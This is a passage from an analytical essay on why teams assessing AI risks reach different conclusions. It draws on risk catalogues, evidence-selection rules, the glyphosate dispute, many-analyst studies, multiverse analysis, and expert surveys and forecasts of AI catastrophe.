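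Because frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, two frameworks can differ widely in which ones they include. If two teams each picked eight subdomains at random, they would share about 2.7 (8 × 8 / 24) and cover about 13.3 in total, an overlap of roughly 20%. Real frameworks probably overlap more because authors favour the same popular subjects, but Slattery and colleagues don't report the overlap between pairs.

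These frameworks were also written to answer different questions. Thirteen of the 74 documents were about large language models, ten were about generative AI and four were about artificial general intelligence. A classification of chatbot harms need not cover everything in a classification of risks from AI in general. The spread therefore overstates how much teams would differ if they all received the same question.

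The Repository is one team's selection, and some of its rules affect these figures. Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents. A document had to include a term for AI, one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The team could have missed a paper that set out a "typology" of AI "threats", unless a citation led them to it or an expert recommended it.

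The screening software also nearly missed an important paper. One condition for stopping was that four papers the team already knew to be important had come up. Only three had, and the software had placed the fourth several thousand records further down the queue. Slattery and colleagues attributed this to a bug and switched to a different model, which showed each screener the missing paper within the first two records. They then rechecked records they had rejected. Checking for known papers was sensible, but the team had no similar check for unfamiliar ones among the 9,343 records that nobody screened.

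The published reliability figures cover only the selection of documents. Besides the small trial of title screening described earlier, two people checked 10% of the full texts (about nine documents) and agreed on all of them. The average of 8 out of 24 depends on a later step that has no agreement figure, in which one person assigned each risk to a subdomain and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

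Two of the team's rules probably make coverage look narrower than it is. When a risk fitted several subdomains, the coder chose the most relevant one, so a framework with a single entry on AI-generated disinformation would get credit under misinformation or malicious use, but not both. The team also excluded documents on a single category of risk, which kept out any paper devoted entirely to AI welfare. The 3% figure therefore measures how often broad frameworks mention AI welfare, not how much researchers write about it.

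The catalogue's first public version, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents, sorted into 23 subdomains. The team added 22 documents by March 2025 and another nine by December 2025. The March 2026 version has more than twice as many risks as the first but only one more subdomain, for interactions between AI systems. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that new documents mostly repeat known kinds of risk. However, the same team sorted the new risks into categories it had already made, so an independent team might have found more that didn't fit.

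The share of recommended documents that qualified also fell, from 22 of 44 in the first period to 9 of 78 in the second. Perhaps few eligible frameworks are left to find, or perhaps people have been recommending less suitable ones.

### Which studies count as evidence

Rules about which types of publication to accept can exclude much of the AI literature. Of the 74 documents in the Repository, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 8 are conference papers, 26 are preprints and 15 are reports. A team that accepted only journal articles and conference papers would have excluded 41 of them, or 55%.

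Excluding company documents would cause a different problem, because companies are often the only source of information about their own models. Bengio and colleagues cite a source they mark as affiliated with the AI industry for 11 of their 12 examples of language systems. Both international reports therefore use grey literature, which is material published outside journals, such as company reports, government papers and blog posts.

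The UK government procedures allow sources without peer review but require them to be "high-quality". The 2025 edition repeats this rule and lists some indicators of quality. According to Bengio, a high-quality source:

- makes an original contribution that advances the field;
- engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately;
- discusses possible objections in good faith;
- describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them;
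- is clear about the limitations of those methods;
- has influenced other scientists.

These indicators are reasonable, but a second team would struggle to apply them consistently. Bengio does not say how many a source must meet or which matter most. For example, a system card is the document in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests. It typically contains original data and attracts a lot of attention, but it may describe the tests only partly and rarely discusses objections or earlier research in much depth. One screener might reject it for failing half the list, while another might accept it as the best evidence available. Both editions cite system cards, so the writers evidently accepted some.

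Influence is a particularly awkward criterion in a fast-moving field. The cut-off for the 2025 edition was 5 December 2024, so a preprint from November 2024 had only a few weeks to influence anyone. A second team could drop influence, require clear methods and stated limitations, and have two people rate each source. The two raters might then agree quite well, but the team would have written most of the selection rule itself.

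The introduction to the 2026 edition does not repeat the indicators. The 2025 edition, the 2026 edition and the UN Panel's report all lack a search strategy and a list of excluded sources. Their reference lists are long, with 1,366 entries in the 2025 edition, 1,451 in the 2026 edition and 386 in the UN report, which lists some entries twice. But if an important study is missing, a reader can't tell whether the authors rejected it or never found it. A second team that included the study might be disagreeing with the authors' judgement or correcting an oversight.

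The International AI Safety Report marks industry sources with an asterisk, which helps readers judge them, but the rule for assigning it changed between editions. In 2025 a preprint got an asterisk if at least half its authors worked for a for-profit AI company, whereas in 2026 a paper needed more than half. A preprint with two company authors out of four would therefore get an asterisk under the 2025 rule but not under the 2026 rule.

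Cut-off dates can matter more than any of this. OpenAI released the o3 results after the 2025 edition's cut-off but before publication. They included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added an opening note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the authors wrote their risk assessments. A team with a cut-off one month later would have had to reconsider those assessments. Capabilities can change a lot in a little over a year. According to the United Nations report, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

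Language is a less visible filter. Slattery and colleagues excluded non-English documents because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. The UN Panel has no stated language rule, but its members warn that evidence on the impacts of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Their references include Russian-language posts about models from the Russian companies Sber and Yandex. The Panel has a Russian member, and a panel without one might well have missed these posts.

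### Glyphosate: two agencies, two conclusions

Such choices can combine to produce opposite official conclusions, as in the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

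EFSA's conclusion, like IARC's, was about whether glyphosate is a hazard. The common explanation that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it does so at realistic doses, therefore doesn't explain much of the difference here. The agencies also differed in the evidence they admitted, the substance they assessed and the way they weighed the results.

IARC uses only publicly available evidence. EFSA and the German institute that prepared its assessment also had the full reports of unpublished studies, which manufacturers must submit to regulators. A review article had summarised many of these reports, but IARC's experts decided it gave too little detail to evaluate the studies. EFSA therefore had more animal studies, while outsiders could check more of IARC's evidence, so both rules are defensible.

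IARC and EFSA also assessed different substances. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and the commercial products that contain it, while EFSA considered only the active ingredient. The commercial products also contain chemicals that help glyphosate get into leaves, some of which are more toxic than glyphosate. This mattered most for studies of DNA damage, where EFSA pointed out that other ingredients might have caused the positive results from commercial products. Farmers use the products rather than pure glyphosate, so studies of farmers fit IARC's question better than EFSA's.

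The agencies also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. In several mouse experiments, a few more animals developed tumours at higher doses. IARC relied on trend tests, which check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all groups. The original study reports had mostly compared each treated group with the untreated one.

The choice of statistical test can change whether a result is significant. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice evenly spaced doses, starting at zero, and find 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. Comparing the highest-dose group with the untreated group gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A trend test on all four groups gives about 0.025, which is below the threshold.

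EFSA accepted that trend tests produced some significant results but gave them little weight. It argued that the separate comparisons were not significant, that the pattern was inconsistent across studies and that the increases occurred at very high doses. It also noted that untreated mice in other experiments had developed tumours at similar rates. In 2016 Christopher Portier, who had advised IARC's experts, and more than 90 other scientists published a criticism of this reasoning.

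These effects can be partly separated. The main studies of people were public, so both agencies could use them, and they reached similar conclusions. IARC called the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans "limited", and EFSA called it "very limited". The animal evidence mattered more to the outcome. Under IARC's rules, limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals normally lead to "probably carcinogenic". With less than sufficient evidence in animals, the usual result would have been "possibly carcinogenic". The classification therefore depended heavily on how the experts interpreted small numbers of tumours in mice, including some from an industry study that both agencies had.

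In 2020 Portier applied trend tests to a larger set of animal studies, including the manufacturers' studies, and again concluded that glyphosate causes cancer in rodents. This suggests that how the evidence was weighed mattered more than the extra studies. But by then Portier had been an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, and a neutral team might have judged the same results differently. The choice of studies also affects the weighing, because each additional study without a tumour increase makes the increases in other studies look less consistent.

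Two teams assessing an AI model could disagree for much the same reasons. Developers don't publish all their test results, and the United Nations report notes that government experts mostly see what developers choose to share. A team with access to confidential results would be in EFSA's position, and a team restricted to public documents would be in IARC's. The teams would also have to decide what to assess. The UN Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone. A model without its safeguards may be much more dangerous than the product the public uses, so a government asking whether "the model" is dangerous should specify which it means.

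## How analysts reach different results from the same data

The two agencies that assessed glyphosate had different evidence as well as different methods, so we can't use their dispute to measure how much disagreement comes from analysis alone. The organisers of a many-analyst study can measure this by giving the same data and question to many teams that work separately. The teams usually have plenty of room to differ because, as *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* points out, theories rarely restrict how researchers should analyse their data.

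### Skin tone and red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 61 analysts in 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and the referees they had played under. They asked each team whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The results were odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players with the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

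The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, factors such as a player's position that analysts try to hold constant.

The full range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. The two highest estimates were extremely imprecise, and the confidence interval for the top one ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Nineteen of the 29 teams reported estimates between 1.2 and 1.5.

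Expertise explained little of the spread. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical backgrounds, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data had a correlation of only 0.14 with their results. But with only 29 teams, the confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior belief could have had a moderate influence.

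Expert reviewers' confidence in a team's method was also unrelated to the size of the team's estimate. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later many-analyst study in epidemiology, cites a reanalysis in which the methods that peers trusted more gave more similar results. Weaker analyses may therefore explain some of the spread in estimates.

### Brain scans

In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a similar experiment on brain imaging. As *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes it, 70 teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and had to answer nine yes/no questions, each about whether a particular brain region was active. Each team processed the scans differently, according to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, and the teams disagreed substantially on most of the questions.

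Each team in this experiment first produced a map with a statistic for every point in the brain, then applied a threshold to decide which points counted as active. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present images, argues that people who cite the experiment usually omit that the maps from a large group of teams were strongly correlated before the teams applied thresholds. If the threshold is 3.1 and two teams get 3.0 and 3.2 for the same region, they will give opposite answers although they found nearly the same thing. Much of the disagreement probably arose this way.

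The epidemiologists' paper attributes the mixed results partly to which software analysts chose and how they corrected for testing many points at once. These choices can affect the results and still account for only a small share of the variation.

### Immigration and support for social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why analysts' results differ. They thought earlier organisers, including those of the brain-imaging experiment, had had little success with the few variables they used, such as software and peer ratings. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries, asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and healthcare, and recorded every step of each team's work.

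The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. A little over half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed a negative effect and 17% a positive one. The teams also wrote 89 conclusions, with some teams giving separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data couldn't test it.

Breznau and colleagues tested 107 recorded decisions and team characteristics as possible explanations for why the teams' results differed. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. Researcher characteristics, including expertise and prior attitudes, explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

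The teams' choices must have produced even the unexplained variance, because the numbers came out of computer code. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models by combining such choices, and even there 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance, probably because the effect of one choice depends on the others. Leaving out a country, for example, might raise the estimate in one model and lower it in another. A team's main choices are therefore a poor guide to its result.

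The teams mostly disagreed about the direction and significance of effects close to zero. Figures in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), a reanalysis of the same experiment, imply that the middle 80% of the estimates lay within a band only about 0.12 standard deviations wide.

### A sample of ordinary studies

The organisers of these experiments may have picked questions that analysts were especially likely to disagree on. The results of the experiments are also hard to average. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* could compare only three many-analyst papers in the social sciences, because others reported yes/no answers, incompatible units or several results per team.

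In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study, using the original data. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% led to the same conclusion as the original study, 24% to no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% to the opposite effect.

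All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If every claim had the same 74% chance of surviving each reanalysis, all five analysts would agree with the original conclusion for only about 22% of claims (0.74 to the fifth power). So the disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies. Nearly half of the conclusions based on experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those based on observational data. The figure for observational data is probably the better guide to questions about AI's effects on jobs or politics, where experiments are difficult.

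The analysts' self-rated expertise again made no visible difference, though most of them rated themselves highly. The 74% may be slightly too high. The analysts had access to the original papers, which could have influenced them to use the original methods, and the organisers had already removed studies whose results they couldn't reproduce. But some analysts may have wanted to find something new.

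### Was the question too vague?

The main objection to the football experiment is that the teams weren't all answering the same question. Two sociologists who reanalysed it identified at least four interpretations of the question. Some teams compared dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most asked whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and still others tried unusual methods because they knew the standard ones were already covered.

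This matters because two interpretations can have different correct answers. Suppose defenders get more red cards and dark-skinned players are more often defenders. A simple comparison of dark-skinned and light-skinned players would then show a gap in red cards even if every referee were fair, while a comparison of players in the same position would not.

The sociologists chose the question about unequal treatment and ran 486 defensible analyses of it. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Two extreme teams in the original study account for most of that fall. Without them, the original standard deviation would have been about 0.18, which is still three times as large as 0.06, so the objection has some merit.

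However, clarifying the question did not settle whether the effect was statistically significant. In the reanalysis, 68% of the estimates were significant, almost exactly the same share as among the original teams. Two people had chosen all 486 analyses, so independent teams would probably have varied more. Among ten original teams that had clearly asked about unequal treatment, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10.

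*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Pörtner, 2025) tested the objection more directly by having 146 teams do the same task three times. The teams estimated how a US programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation had changed those immigrants' chance of working full-time. In the first round, the teams chose their own approach. In the second, the organisers specified which people to compare, and in the third they also supplied cleaned data.

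The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Specifying the comparison did not reduce the spread, partly because some teams did not follow the instructions. Cleaned data seemed to reduce it, but the fall in variance was not statistically significant. Peer review and experience had no detectable effect.

About three quarters of the original spread remained when every team had the same question, comparison and data. The first-round question was already more precise than the football one, so there was less vagueness to remove. Vague questions seem to cause only some of the disagreement.

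### AI agents as analysts

Recruiting 146 teams is expensive, but researchers can run AI agents hundreds of times. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran et al., 2026) gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agent had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a statistical model and decide whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on two Claude models and two Qwen models, all from 2025, so current models might behave differently.

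According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on AI analysts, the agents' effect sizes and conclusions varied about as much as those in human many-analyst studies, although an AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports methodologically sound. This is further evidence that a precise target does not remove the variation in results. Changing the agents' model or persona also shifted the results, even among the analyses judged sound.

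*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested the influence of prior belief by giving agents personas with opposing beliefs in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Agents with the same data and question often reached opposing conclusions by trying different kinds of analysis. An instruction to hold a belief probably influences an analysis more than the private opinion of a scientist who is trying to be fair. The experiment shows that analysts have enough freedom to reach either answer, but not how often human researchers use it.

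*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI models' results changed between runs even when the settings were identical. The study covered only one task and gave the models a single attempt at writing the code.

### Running every defensible analysis

The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of decisions an analyst makes. Five decisions with three defensible options each allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 analyses, and ten such decisions allow 59,049. The football reanalysis had five decisions with three options and one with two, which gives 243 × 2 = 486 analyses.

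A multiverse analysis runs all of these combinations and reports the whole spread of results. A specification curve is a graph that puts the results in order and shows which choices led to each one. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. State exactly which quantity to estimate.
2. List the decisions and the defensible options for each. Leave out options that would distort the answer. The football reanalysts did not control for goals scored, for example, because a player who has been sent off has less time to score.
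3. Run every combination and record the estimate and its confidence interval.
4. Plot the estimates from smallest to largest, and mark under each one the options that produced it.
5. Look for options that cluster at one end. In the football data, controlling for a player's club lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12 on average.
6. To test the curve as a whole, shuffle the data so that any real relationship disappears, then repeat all the analyses many times. Count how often a shuffled curve looks as strong as the real one.

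The last step is useful because all the analyses share the same data, so 200 significant results out of 243 would not be 200 independent pieces of evidence.

The method also normally treats its options as equally good, and it covers only those its authors thought of, which can be a serious gap. *ForkSCOPE* reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI agents' analyses did not fit a fixed list of choices, and that in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

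### Choosing which results to pool

In a meta-analysis, analysts choose which studies to pool and how to pool them, and a multiverse analysis can vary both choices. Suppose four studies measure, in standard deviations, how much a chatbot improves novices' performance on a laboratory task. Two journal articles report effects of 0.10 (standard error 0.10) and 0.40 (standard error 0.20), a preprint reports 0.50 (standard error 0.20), and a company report gives 0.00 (standard error 0.10).

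A review team could include or exclude the preprint, include or exclude the company report, and weight the studies equally or by precision. (Common methods that allow for real differences between studies weight them somewhere in between.) These three choices produce eight analyses, which the table lists in the order of a specification curve.

| Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Preprint | Company report | Weighting |
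|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.22 | no | yes | precision |
| 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.25 | yes | yes | precision |
| 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.34 | no | no | precision |
| 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.33 | no | yes | equal |
| 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.38 | yes | no | precision |
| 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.47 | no | no | equal |
| 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 | yes | yes | equal |
| 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.53 | yes | no | equal |

Six of the eight results are statistically significant. The other two come from analyses that exclude the preprint and weight by precision. One team could honestly report that the chatbot has no clear effect, and another that it improves performance by a third of a standard deviation.

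A published dispute depended on much the same choices, although it concerned estimates from one experiment rather than separate studies. Borjas and Breznau pooled the 1,253 estimates from the immigration experiment to see whether researchers' political views predicted their results. They calculated that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 standard deviations higher than those of anti-immigration teams, a statistically significant difference. Five research design decisions accounted for about two thirds of that difference.

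This contradicted the original finding that prior attitudes mattered little. Borjas and Breznau argued that the first analysis had hidden the effect of ideology by controlling for the teams' research designs. If ideology influences results through the choice of design, holding the design constant removes most of that influence from the estimate.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but found an error in how they had coded some variables. The error effectively removed four teams, whose 80 data points went against the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when Auspurg and Brüderl returned to the outcome measure and weighting of the 2022 paper.

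They then ran a specification curve of 84 models, described in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The effect was significant in only three: the version Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants. The claim of ideological bias therefore depended on which teams were included and how they were weighted. But the post's title slightly overstates the result. All 84 models use the same 71 teams, few of which were anti-immigration, so the models could have missed a modest bias.

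### Choices made in prose

People who write narrative assessments face similar choices. For a paragraph on AI-assisted cyberattacks, they decide which study to put first, how much to trust a company's own tests, what to compare the results with, how much weight to give older models, and whether to write that AI "can", "may" or "does" help attackers. With three options for each of these five choices, there are again 243 possible paragraphs. Nobody can reconstruct the other 242, because the writers don't record the options they considered.

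None of the many-analyst experiments gave teams a mixed set of documents and asked for a written assessment, so we don't know how much such assessments would vary between teams. The most relevant evidence is probably how the immigration teams interpreted their own numbers, since narrative assessments consist mostly of this kind of interpretation. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained at most about a third of the variation in conclusions.

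Mistakes are also harder to find in prose than in code. Breznau and colleagues reran every team's code, and some results changed after they found errors or models that didn't match what the team had intended. To check a narrative assessment, someone would have to reread the cited studies and guess how the authors reached each conclusion.

Comparing two assessments by their verdicts could exaggerate the disagreement, as it did with the brain scans. A phrase such as "robust evidence" works as a threshold, so two panels with nearly the same view could fall on opposite sides of it.

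Panels also discuss the evidence before they publish, which can produce agreement that wasn't there at the start. After the football teams discussed their results, the standard deviation of their leaders' beliefs fell from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale. In the final survey, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown, although their estimates still differed. Such a cautious conclusion might well be reproducible. But Silberzahn and colleagues had collected each team's answer before the discussion, so readers can see how much the teams disagreed, whereas a panel report normally includes only the conclusion its members agreed on.

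## How expert ratings and forecasts become a ranking of risks

Surveys and forecasting tournaments record each expert's answer, so outsiders can see how much the experts disagreed. The organisers still have to turn those answers into a list of priorities. They choose whom to invite, how to word the questions, how to combine the answers, and how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one. A second team could reasonably make each of these choices differently.

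### Who is invited and who answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events) and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Over four months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

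The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction from AI, the figures were about 0.4% and 3%, respectively. The 3% that Saeri's team quotes as the tournament's estimate is therefore the AI experts' figure, which is about eight times the superforecasters'.

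Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so two ordinary panels would probably be much closer together. Some of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups were closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years.

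Survey organisers can choose whom to invite but not who replies. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart received answers from 2,778 people. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

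Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. A reader who commented on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey, but acknowledged that the organisers had taken steps against this bias and had found no evidence of it at the level of individual questions. Based on the lower figure of 38%, the share of everyone invited who would have given 10% or more could still be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would have, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but having thousands of respondents doesn't narrow that range.

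The Delphi study of 24 AI risks has a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues could track replies for 826 of the experts they approached, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America.

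To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. AI Impacts surveys a different population. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Risk specialists know the arguments better, but some chose the field because they were already worried. I don't think either group is clearly the right one to ask, and a government that commissions a survey may not realise it has chosen between them.

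The Delphi experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. This is reasonable, since few people understand both bioweapons and labour markets, but it means that a somewhat different group rated each risk. If security specialists tend to be more pessimistic than economists, cyberattacks could rank above unemployment even if the two groups would agree after studying both subjects.

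### How the wording moves the answers

The AI Impacts surveys contain a well-known example of inconsistent answers. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

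The questions about extinction show a smaller effect that matters more for ranking risks. AI Impacts has used four versions, and its *FAQ* gives a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The 10% version specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. One of the 5% versions covered extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, from AI advances of any kind. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, yet its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one had to notice the contradiction. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

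Expert answers can be very stable when the wording of the question stays the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that machines better than humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect. In 2023 a much larger group again gave a median of 5%. Survey organisers have rarely put the same question about AI risk to a new sample, and by that standard the result is reproducible. But the 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT and seven years of rapid progress, which should have given them better evidence. The unchanged answer may just be the number people choose when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about.

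Organisers can also misreport what they asked. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, originally reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality, and their average prediction was 23%. That average is not the probability of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose the rapid scenario, they would also be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the error.

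The definition of "catastrophe" probably matters more than any of this. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The tournament's definition required around 800 million deaths. Saeri's team notes that forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, while its own panel gave dangerous capabilities 21.5%. Much of that difference must come from the definitions, so it is not a sixty-fold disagreement between experts.

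Even within the Delphi study, the definition covers events of very different sizes. Dividing its $100 billion loss threshold by its threshold of a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, while US regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million. An expert thinking of financial losses was therefore judging a far milder event than one thinking of deaths. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year and would have counted as near-certain catastrophes.

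### What recent panels put at the top

The Delphi study provides the most detailed recent ranking. In late 2025, its experts considered each risk over the next five years and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity if governments and companies carry on as they are. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

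| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

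The order within this top five means very little. All five severity scores lie within 0.05 of one another, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap. Saeri and colleagues calculated those intervals by repeatedly resampling their experts' answers, so the intervals indicate how much the results might change with other experts from the same pool, but not with a team that recruited differently or rewrote the questions.

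The assumption about mitigations changes which risks make the list. Competitive dynamics (companies and states racing to build AI) falls from 16.6% to 7%, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The organisers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

A second question in the same study gave a different ranking. All the experts, whatever their specialism, picked the three risks that concerned them most:

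- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If the experts had picked at random, each of the 24 risks would have been chosen by 12.5% of them, so even the most popular choice had only about twice the support expected by chance. Three risks appear in both the top five concerns and the top five by severity. That is an overlap of 43% (three of seven distinct risks), even though the experts came from one panel and used one list of risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns and twentieth by severity.

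These results also depend on how the list divides up the risks. Disinformation, loss of consensus reality and false information are separate entries, but people who fear that AI will make it harder to know what is true could choose any of them. A single entry covering all three might well have ranked first. Welfare risks to AI systems scored low, but none of the ten types of harm in the rating guide covered harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these low scores as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

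The Delphi ranking is hard to check against other surveys because they used different lists of risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers called the automation of AI research a serious or primary risk. The Delphi study listed AI development as one of several abilities under "dangerous capabilities", so its experts couldn't rank it separately. The survey was also so small that, even if its researchers had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 76%.

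In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, without having to choose between them. For every scenario, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than half said so about several, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. These ratings are good evidence that researchers worry about many risks, but they give a government little help in deciding which risks to put first.

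None of these rankings accounts for how easily a government could reduce each risk. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports ratings of both importance and tractability, but for 105 areas of technical safety research rather than for risks. A government would need both ratings for each risk to know where its money would do the most good.

### Combining the answers

Suppose four experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 6.5%. The median, halfway between the middle two, is 3%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.9%. To calculate it:

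1. Turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). The four forecasts become 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the fourth root, because there are four forecasts. The result is about 0.0191.
3. Turn this back into a probability: 0.0191 / 1.0191, or about 1.9%.

The highest answer is about three and a half times the lowest, although the experts' opinions are exactly the same. The rules also react differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

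| Rule | Original forecasts | 20% becomes 40% | 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

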